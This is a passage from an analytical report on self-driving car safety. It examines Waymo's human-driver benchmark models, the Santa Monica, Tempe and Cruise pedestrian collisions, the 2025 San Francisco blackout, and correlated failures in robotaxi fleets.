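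The study is more informative about what happens before an emergency. Waymo's software avoided 72 of the 91 simulated crashes without hard braking or swerving. Attention must contribute to this, since a driver has to notice a car edging out of a side road before slowing down for it. But so do obeying speed limits and waiting for a safe gap, which an attentive person can choose not to do.

Waymo employed all four authors and built the driving software, the simulator and the human model. The outside reconstructions limit how far this could bias the results, and the researchers assumed longer computing delays than the system would normally have. But the reconstructions left out most of the surrounding traffic and used a single version of each crash. A more basic limitation is that every crash in the set originally involved only human road users. Software may get into dangerous situations that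 people don't, and these crashes won't include them. The researchers also did not simulate component faults, such as a failure to recognise an object.

### How much could perception alone prevent?

In 2020, before Waymo had driven enough miles without a driver for a useful crash comparison, IIHS tried to estimate how many crashes better perception could prevent. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* describes a thought experiment in which every vehicle drives itself but makes the same choices about risk as people. The vehicles have perfect sensors, never malfunction and can't be drunk or asleep. The researchers asked which crashes such vehicles would prevent.

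The team used a federal sample of 5,471 American crashes from 2005 to 2007, according to *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022). All the crashes happened between 6 a.m. and midnight and were serious enough to involve emergency medical services and a tow truck. The team sorted the drivers' errors into five groups: perceiving, predicting, planning, carrying out a manoeuvre, and incapacitation.

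Perception errors alone accounted for 23% of crashes and incapacitation for 10%, so the hypothetical vehicles would prevent about a third. Preventing the rest would require other improvements, especially in decision-making. Planning errors contributed to about 40% of crashes, and in Mueller's breakdown, speeding and illegal manoeuvres were the most common of these errors in the remaining crashes. An attentive driver can still do 50 in a 30 zone, and so can an automated vehicle if its designers let passengers request a faster trip.

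The one-third estimate depends heavily on how the researchers counted. If a driver was both speeding and looking at a phone, they assumed that the crash would still happen, although an attentive driver might have braked in time. The sample also leaves out the hours after midnight, so it misses many drunk drivers. Both choices probably make attention and sobriety look less important than they are. However, the researchers also assumed perfect sensors, which is generous.

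This third is too different from the 68% fall that IIHS later found for Waymo to subtract one from the other and credit the remaining 35 points to cautious driving. The one-third estimate assumes that all vehicles are automated, while Waymo's cars share the road with people who run red lights and fail to stop. It covers fairly serious crashes across the country, while the 68% includes milder ones and comes from four cities. The estimate is also a share of crashes, not a difference in rates per mile like the 68%. Vehicles had also changed in the roughly 15 years between the two sets of data.

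The later result still weakly supports the idea that cautious driving matters. If perfect perception would prevent only a third of crashes even with every car automated, a single company's cars in mixed traffic would have trouble reaching 68% through perception alone. But attention may prevent more crashes than IIHS estimated in 2020. The 20 Chandler crashes that Waymo's software avoided by adjusting early are better evidence, since the simulation shows what the car did differently, though not how much of that an attentive human would also have done.

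### The Reference Driver

NIEON needs people to define when each kind of surprise begins, and it can brake and swerve in only a few fixed ways. Waymo and Delft University of Technology have since built a successor that works out its own timing and chooses its own manoeuvre. Waymo calls it the Reference Driver (ReD). *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Communications*) describes the model. Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo.

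*Active inference* is a theory from neuroscience that living things act to keep what they sense close to what they expect and prefer. For a driver, this mostly means keeping a desired speed, staying in lane and not hitting anything. The model predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle, and gives more weight to those that obey traffic rules until that vehicle starts to break them. It keeps its current plan until enough surprise has accumulated, then compares a limited number of new plans and picks the one that best balances crash risk, harsh braking and other drawbacks.

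One of the published simulations shows where the response time comes from. Two cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 1.5 seconds apart, when the leading car brakes hard:

- For the first 0.6 seconds, the model does not register the braking, because people can't detect very small changes in the apparent size of a car ahead.
- Surprise then builds up for another 0.6 seconds before the model switches to an emergency plan.
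- Moving a foot from the accelerator to the brake takes 0.2 seconds.

The total is 1.4 seconds, and in a different situation the same process would give a different total.

Schumann and colleagues tuned ReD by hand on two kinds of conflict, then tested it with the same settings on a third, in which a car turns right into the driver's path at a junction. ReD reproduced much of what people do, including their failures. In a simulator study at the University of Leeds, an oncoming car swerved into the participants' lane at one of three angles. At the middle angle, most participants crashed, probably because they couldn't tell which way to escape. ReD crashed in 82% of its runs at that angle, and in 52% when the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans. It matched people's steering less well. When the other car came only partly into the lane, ReD typically steered at least half a second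 later than people did.

Building in human limits makes sense for testing whether a car drives at least as well as a competent person. It also means a car could beat ReD in some situations and still crash often.

Waymo says that ReD can model "proactive avoidance", in which a driver anticipates a risk and never enters the conflict. This would fill the main gap in NIEON. But in all three published tests another vehicle does something sudden, and none involves a pedestrian. Researchers also set the model's desired speed and safety margins, so its estimate of how slowly a careful person would drive past a school depends partly on those settings. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can test how much these choices matter.

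### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, described the collision in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

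The car had been travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph, and Waymo calls the difference a demonstration of its "material safety benefit". The post doesn't name the model but links to Waymo's 2022 article on benchmarking, so the model is presumably NIEON.

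The difference in impact speed is plausible and worth having. At NIEON's maximum braking force, braking a quarter of a second earlier is enough to reduce the impact speed from 14 mph to 6 mph. But Waymo's post omits the modelled human's response time and the distance at which the girl became visible, so outsiders can't check the 14 mph figure. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, calls on Waymo to release the video, which would also show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

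In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to the comparison itself. He argues that NIEON measures only the reaction after a child appears, and not whether the driver should already have slowed down. He considers a child stepping out from between vehicles at drop-off time an ordinary event, and says a careful person would drive accordingly or take another street. He also told Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

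A rough calculation supports this objection. Braking with a given force over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the *square* of a car's speed. For Waymo's car, which slowed from 17 to 6 mph, that amount was 17² − 6² = 253. The square of 15 is only 225, so a car arriving at 15 mph and braking just as hard from the same spot would have stopped before reaching the girl. A 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet before the point of impact. NIEON can't measure the benefit of driving 2 mph slower, because its simulated driver starts at the same 17 mph.

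Waymo's defenders could reply that giving the simulated human the car's speed may also make human drivers look safer than they are. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco points out that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones and many people don't. If the typical driver passes that spot at 25 mph, a simulated human who starts at 17 mph is already unusually careful. The dispute is partly about which human driver to compare the car with. Waymo's car may well have done better than the typical driver on that street but worse than the careful driver Koopman has in mind.

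Local opinion was also divided. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* quotes a parent from a street-safety group who wants more Waymos in the city because they stop at stop signs and react quickly. The Teamsters union, which sees robotaxis as a threat to its members' jobs, asked California to suspend Waymo's permit indefinitely.

Two federal investigations appear to be still open in December 2026. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation five days after the crash, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of Waymo's driving system. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the time of day and the children nearby. It also plans to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools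 at drop-off and pick-up times. If the system is designed to slow down there only to meet the posted limit, every car in the fleet would probably approach such a street in much the same way.

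## Two pedestrian collisions the software did not understand

The Waymo in Santa Monica detected a child and braked for her. In two earlier crashes, in Tempe, Arizona, and in San Francisco, the cars' sensors detected a pedestrian well before the impact, but the software misinterpreted the sensor data. Neither error came from distraction or fatigue. In San Francisco, the car's fallback almost certainly added to the victim's injuries.

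### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added an experimental automated driving system. The system did all the driving while an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it and take over in an emergency.

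The system had a narrow operational design domain. It engaged only on routes Uber had mapped, and in Tempe Uber limited it to 45 mph and excluded motorways, heavy rain and snow. Uber's test cars had driven this 11-mile loop about 50,000 times. The crash happened within these limits, on a dry road with street lighting, but the engineers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Such people were foreseeable here, because a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath, although signs told pedestrians not to cross. The city later counted 66 pedestrians on this stretch in one day, though a nearby concert probably raised the number.

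According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software put each object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and its likely goal, which depended on its class. For example, the software generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object in the "other" class had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and started again.

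The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg. The table shows how the software classified her from then on.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and stationary |
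| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it treated her as stationary again, because a single position gives no speed or direction. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to build up a new history, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a car or a cyclist would. She was walking across the road from left to right. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

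The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, but it did not need the correct class to avoid her, because anything that keeps moving sideways towards a car's lane is a hazard. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it could have detected this movement however it classified her. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions.

#### A pause before braking

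Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they programmed the software to hold off braking for up to one second in an emergency. They defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the human took over first. It did not warn the human that the delay had begun. If the car could still avoid the collision afterwards, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed down gradually, because the engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

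In Tempe, the pause began 1.2 seconds before the impact and ended with 0.2 seconds left. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The pause was a poor design, but removing it would have made little difference here. Under Uber's limits, the brakes needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full force, which was more time than remained. A rough calculation suggests that without the pause the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. To stop in time within those limits, it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds, or 42 metres, before reaching her. The radar had first detected her 3.5 seconds before that point, so the decisive failure was in predicting her path.

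A simpler system might have done better. The Volvo came from the factory with automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever it was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its factory system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The real result could have been worse, since Volvo assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling at about the system's upper limit for pedestrians, 43 mph. Still, the simulations are some evidence for narrow systems, because one built mainly to brake for obstacles would probably have helped when the system driving the whole route did not.

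#### The supervisor

The human supervisor was the last safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her last long look down began about six seconds before the impact and ended one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

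The NTSB also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. People who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop watching it, which the agency calls automation complacency. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber rarely checked the recordings from inside its cars. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). Its safety case therefore depended on the kind of human attention that automation is supposed to make unnecessary.

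After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in each car, monitored their attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also allowed its own software to brake hard to soften an impact. Uber told investigators that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun to brake more than four seconds before the impact. That is encouraging, but a different crash would be a harder test, because engineers who know how a crash happened can be expected to fix what caused it. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer of driverless vehicles, in December 2020.

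### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, one of its cars was waiting at a red light with no passengers, and a Nissan with a human driver was in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both set off across the junction. A woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

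The main technical account is a review by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Cruise (2024) commissioned the review and published it with a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that the law firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise. Cruise also blacked out large parts of the technical review, but the times and speeds in it are detailed enough to follow what happened.

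Unlike Uber's software, Cruise's classified the pedestrian correctly from the start. It had tracked her for 35 seconds by the time the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. Shortly before the impact, the paths the software predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But it compared each path only with the Cruise car's own route, and neither crossed that route, so the car carried on.

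The Nissan carried the woman forward on its bonnet and roof and then threw her into the Cruise car's lane. During this time, the software classified and tracked her only intermittently. She landed about 21 feet (6.5 metres) in front of the car, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The software detected something in the road ahead and ordered the car to brake and swerve a quarter of a second before impact. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.

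#### Could the car have stopped?

Exponent judges that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. This is clearly right if the driver reacts only when she lands in the lane, since people take more than a second to react even to a hazard they expect. Software can react faster, and Exponent calculates that the car would have missed her if it had commanded full braking as soon as she landed.

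But the Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, in view of the Cruise car's cameras. Exponent allows a human driver two to three seconds to react to that collision and just over a second to brake, and concludes that this is too long. Adding the two times overstates the time needed, because a braking car takes longer to reach the person in front of it. A driver who reacted in two seconds would have begun to brake 0.9 seconds before the impact, and Exponent says the car needed 0.78 seconds. Most drivers would probably still have hit her, but a quick one might not have. Software that braked in response to a collision in the next lane would have had about two seconds to spare.

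Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, also criticises the car for accelerating earlier, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while the woman was crossing its lane. It sped up because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care when someone is in a crosswalk. The extra speed also left less time to respond when something unexpected happened. Cruise's staff later called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that developers' views of what is reasonable should not replace methodical safety engineering.

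#### Why the car moved again

The car came to a stop 1.78 seconds after it hit her. If it had stayed there, this would have been a serious collision that another driver had caused. It moved off again about a twentieth of a second later:

1. The collision software used the latest tracking data to work out which part of the car had been hit. The woman was lying too low and too close for the lidar (laser sensors) to detect most of her. Only one raised leg was in view, pointing towards the next lane, and the software concluded that the impact had been on the car's side.
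2. Cruise's engineers had ranked this kind of side impact as less severe than a frontal one. It called for the car to stop in the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic, instead of making an emergency stop where it was.
3. The car was already in the outermost lane. But the lane's edge had the wrong label on the digital map, so the software rejected the position and looked for another.
4. The car drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph, dragging the woman underneath it.
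5. Her body resisted the movement, and one rear wheel turned out of step with the others. The software treated this as a fault in the car and ordered it to stop. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after first hitting her.

Without this fault response, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The check on the wheels limited the harm, even though the software never determined that a person was under the car.

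Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or a software fault. A camera on the car's left side recorded the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The software's uncertainty about what it had hit did not affect its response, because it treated any object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian or cyclist. The car was therefore programmed to drive on after some collisions with people, and it misjudged which kind of collision this was.

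### When pulling over is the wrong way to stop

After most minor collisions, the kerb is usually a better minimal risk condition than a traffic lane, where a stopped car blocks the road and may cause another crash. But if a person is under the car, staying in the lane is much safer than moving even a short distance to a better parking place. Koopman therefore calls a minimal risk condition "at best, a relative statement".

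*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues that driving systems need hierarchies of such conditions, because they can fail in many different ways. A hierarchy is a ranked set of fallbacks, from which the system selects the best one still available. Cruise's cars had a ladder of five "degraded states":

- **DS1:** A harmless fault. The car works until the end of its shift.
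- **DS2:** A tolerable fault in a safety system. The car finishes its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot.
- **DS3:** A fault that puts safe driving at risk. The car pulls over to a safe place at the roadside.
- **DS4:** A partial failure of the main driving system. A backup slows the car gradually and steers it away from places such as junctions.
- **DS5:** A total failure of the main driving system. The car stops quickly in its lane.

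This is a reasonable way to deal with breakdowns, but it ranks the fallbacks only by what the car can still do. It treats stopping in the lane as a last resort for a badly damaged car, although in San Francisco that was the best choice for a car that could drive perfectly well. More fallbacks would not have helped, because stopping in the lane was already one of them. Cruise had separate rules for collisions, which took account of what the car had hit, where and how hard. These rules could have kept the car still, but only if the software had interpreted the impact correctly.

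More generally, a fixed fallback is a poor choice because the right action depends on how likely the system is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that someone is under the car, *H* the harm done by moving in that case, and *C* the harm done by staying put. Moving is better only if *p* × *H* is less than *C*, so *p* must be less than *C*/*H*. If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should stay put unless the chance that someone is underneath is below one in 1,000. The software can't put the chance that low when the car has just hit a possible pedestrian and lost track of them.

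Koopman wants the car to locate every nearby pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone who might be underneath it, before it moves. After a collision, it should wait briefly for remote assistance. In San Francisco, the remote staff connected within about five seconds, while the car was still moving. One of them saw the woman on the bonnet in the slightly delayed video and heard the bumps. Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers were under pressure to clear the road quickly, after much public criticism of its cars for blocking traffic.

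#### The recall

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers a defect in 950 driving systems. After a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car, the software could make the car pull over when it should have stayed still. Cruise changed the collision detection software and reported that the update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

This remedy makes the software better at recognising one kind of collision. It is narrower than Koopman's rule, which would keep the car still even when the software had failed to recognise what had happened. The recall report also describes no change to how the car responds when another vehicle hits someone nearby.

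Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the defect could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was about 5% to 40%, so the estimate of one in 100 million miles looks somewhat doubtful. Even a rare defect matters in a large fleet. Over the distance Waymo's cars drove in the first half of 2026, Cruise's defect would have led to between one and ten such collisions.

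#### The end of Cruise's taxi service

By the time Cruise met regulators on 3 October, more than 100 of its employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. At most of the meetings that day, Cruise's representatives tried to show a video of the whole event, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later. Its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24% of its workforce. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

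Uber resumed testing after the Tempe crash and kept its self-driving unit for more than two and a half years afterwards. Koopman attributes Cruise's shutdown mainly to the failure to disclose the dragging, not to the San Francisco crash itself. Teoh and colleagues therefore simplify a little when they write that the two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. For the same reasons, what happened to the two companies is weak evidence of how dangerous their software was compared with human drivers.

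### The comparison with human drivers

Defenders of driverless cars can point out that people behaved worse than the software in both cases. In Tempe, the supervisor was watching television. In San Francisco, the Nissan's driver hit a pedestrian without braking and fled, and the police judged that driver most at fault. Human drivers also drag victims, sometimes knowingly. The Cruise car at least braked, stayed at the scene and connected to staff who could talk to the emergency services.

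This is a good objection to banning driverless cars because of one horrifying crash. A fleet that prevents many ordinary collisions could save lives overall even if it occasionally makes a mistake that few human drivers would. To settle the matter for Cruise, we would need to know how often human drivers drag a pedestrian per million miles, and the company's recall filings do not include that figure.

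The objection is a much weaker excuse for the design of the fallback. Exponent concedes that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman complains that the review keeps changing its standard of comparison. When the car accelerates towards a pedestrian, the review relies on the precision of the car's predictions, but when the car fails to brake in time, it compares the car with a human who could not have reacted either. The Nissan driver's conduct is an even lower standard.

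The failures also have different remedies. Police can prosecute a driver who flees, but that does little to change how other drivers behave. Cruise could correct its defect in every car with one update, which is an advantage of identical software. Until it did, all 950 systems could have made the same mistake, and Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road for more than three weeks after the crash.

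## The San Francisco blackout, when many cars asked for help at once

Cruise recalled 950 driving systems for a defect that had injured one person, whereas in the San Francisco blackout of Saturday 20 December 2025, a single problem affected hundreds of Waymo's cars on the same evening. A fire at a PG&E substation had cut off power to 130,000 customers, according to Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*. Nearly a third of the city lost power, traffic lights went dark along major roads, and the city's emergency department advised people to stay at home.

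Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its taxi service:

- **Noon:** The first traffic lights fail. For several hours, Waymo's cars cross the dark junctions without notable trouble.
- **3 p.m.:** Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power.
- **5 p.m.:** Requests for remote assistance rise far above the usual level and answers slow down. Some cars wait at dark junctions.
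- **5:55 p.m.:** Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the recall.
- **Next day:** Service resumes, except where the power is still off.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops, about two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car that can't proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) misreports these stops as more than 1,500 cars. Waymo says some of the stops had causes other than the blackout, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In most of the other cases, staff or tow trucks had to fetch the car.

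### How a cautious rule created a queue

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, explains that the company's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks remote assistance to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and the cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

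One passenger's trip fits this account. Michele Riva told Mijares Torres that his Waymo kept moving through a quieter district, then stopped at a busy, dark junction with many people crossing, a minute from his destination. After a few minutes, he got out and walked. The surge began around sunset, so unlit streets may also have made the cars request confirmation more often, though Waymo has not said so.

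The same staff can cope with a number of requests on one evening and fall far behind with the same number on another. Suppose that ten assistants need an average of one minute per request, so they can answer ten a minute. If 480 requests arrive at random over an hour, or eight a minute, the average wait for a free assistant is about 12 seconds. If all 480 instead arrive within 15 minutes, or 32 a minute, the queue grows by 22 a minute and reaches 330. The staff need another 33 minutes to clear it, so the last car waits that long and the average wait is more than 16 minutes.

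Doubling the staff or halving the number of requests would cut the longest wait to nine minutes. Reducing requests by two-thirds would cut it to about one minute.

Waymo's staffing leaves little capacity for a spike in requests. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If all 829 cars in the blackout area had asked for help at once, 70 assistants would have had about 12 requests each, even if no other car in the fleet had needed help.

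Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. Asking for confirmation is sensible for a single car when an assistant answers within seconds, but the wait depends on how many other cars are asking. Engineers could have tested one car at a thousand dark junctions without discovering this, because the backlog formed only when many cars sent requests at once. They can learn how every copy of the system will behave by testing one, but they also need to test what happens when many copies behave that way together.

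### Independent and shared errors

In the earlier example, 1,000 drivers each had a 1% chance of an error. The average was ten errors whether the drivers were independent or identical copies, but the standard deviation was about 3 in the first case and about 100 in the second. Real fleets lie between these extremes because cars with the same software are still in different positions and face different traffic.

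Let *n* be the number of cars, *p* each car's chance of an error, and ρ the correlation between any two cars' errors, from 0 for independent cars to 1 for perfect copies. The standard deviation is then

√(*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ])

For 1,000 cars and a 1% chance of an error, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Chance that a second car errs if a first one does | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
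|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 99 |

Even a very weak correlation between cars' errors matters in a large fleet. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, if one car's error raises another's chance of error from 1% to 2%, the standard deviation of the number of errors more than triples, because the cars form almost 500,000 pairs. Human drivers are not fully independent either, since black ice or a dark junction can cause many of them to make mistakes at once. But they vary much more than copies of one program in how long they hesitate and what they do next.

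On 20 December, Waymo's cars were well short of the all-or-nothing extreme. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars made more than four crossings for each long stop. Identical software was only part of the problem. The cars also relied on the same staff, so each new request lengthened the wait for those after it. Cars with very different software would have had the same trouble if they had all relied on those 70 people.

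Mijares Torres reports that Elon Musk boasted that Tesla's robotaxis were "unaffected". But according to Smart Cities Dive, those cars had human drivers on board who could judge each junction on the spot. Tesla's experience is therefore little evidence of how its software would have performed without them.

### When the cars block one another

Waymo's cars also blocked one another, as pictures cited by Smith in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* show. He suggests that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. If five Waymos are waiting nose to tail at a dark junction, for example, answering the fifth car first doesn't help, because it can't move until the other four have gone, and by then it may need a new answer. Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are often inadequate, making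 delays even longer than the staff shortage would explain. He was partly speculating, but Waymo later told the city that it had created a triage system.

Smith also questions whether a car that waits like this is Level 4. He argues that if it pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not, Level 3 might be the better label. He has spent four years campaigning for SAE International to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

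Such a standard would be hard to write for one car at a time. Staying put in the lane would have been the right response after the Cruise crash. In a blackout, though, staying put does more harm the more cars do it, and a car can't judge that harm from its own surroundings.

#### Ambulances and fire engines

At least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services that day, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's transport planning agency. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

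Waymo has a hotline for emergency workers who need help with a stopped car, but the surge overwhelmed that too. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that one spent 53 minutes on hold. Since 1 July 2026, California law has required operators of driverless cars to put emergency workers through to a person within 30 seconds.

In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Koopman described the blackout as a preview of an earthquake. An earthquake could be much worse, because it might also cut the phone networks that connect the cars to their assistants. Some experts at first suspected that these networks had failed on 20 December, but Waymo attributes the problem to the volume of requests. The remedy depends on the cause, since extra assistants can't help a car that has no connection.

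### Waymo's reply and the software change

Waymo said that the failed traffic lights were the main cause of the gridlock, which is plausible, as police had to direct traffic at some junctions. Its description of the blackout as a "unique challenge" is less convincing. Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", because California often loses power. Waymo had planned for dark signals, and it could have estimated how many requests for help a large outage would generate.

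Koopman described the episode to Fortune (2025) as an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have stopped the service sooner. Waymo's managers told a city hearing in March 2026 that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. These are fair reasons not to cancel trips at the first dark signal, but weaker reasons to continue for most of an hour while the backlog was visible.

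At the hearing, Waymo apologised and took responsibility for its poor communication with the city. It has made several changes:

- An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.
- Staff can mark a region as blacked out. This gives the cars there more context, so they should request fewer confirmations.
- Hotline staff have had more training, and Waymo says it can bring in more people during major incidents.

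Waymo would not tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity. It also did not commit to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" notices directly into its software.

Marking the region addresses the cause of the backlog. Uniformity helps here, as it did in Cruise's recall, because one update reaches every car. But a fleet-wide update does not always fix the fault, as Waymo's trouble with school buses shows.

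This update carries some risk, because the confirmation checks existed to stop cars from entering junctions when they shouldn't. KQED reports that Waymo said the 7,000 crossings passed without incident. That is encouraging, but if the crossings were independent, the true incident rate could still be as high as about one in 2,300 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, another blackout of the same size would lead to about three incidents. Some of the crossings may also have had an assistant's approval, so they are not purely a test of cars deciding for themselves.

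### Later tests in 2026

No comparable power cut appears to have tested the update by early December 2026, but two other events caused trouble for many of Waymo's cars at once.

On 4 July, dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in the Presidio, a large park in the north of San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some were stuck for so long that they had to be towed. Many people nearby lost phone service. Koopman pointed out that a car without a connection can't get help, and that even if the cars were connected, Waymo's few dozen assistants could not free 100 of them at once. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and did not say whether its cars had lost their connections. The traffic lights were not the problem, so telling the cars about a blackout would not have helped. The jam suggests that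 many of the fleet's cars could still get stuck at the same time.

A few days later, NHTSA said it had found a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers and demanded a solution from the cars' makers, according to *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026). Such interference can happen without a citywide event. On 1 March, a single Waymo had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin.

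The second event was a storm on 18 November. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymos could not get through flooded streets in the city and caused traffic jams. This time, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance. It paused the service at around 11 a.m. This response was closer to what Koopman had asked for after the blackout. Removing cars early limits how many can meet the same trigger, even one that the software handles badly, but it requires advance warning, and a substation fire, unlike a forecast storm, usually comes without any.

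## School buses, closed lanes and police signals

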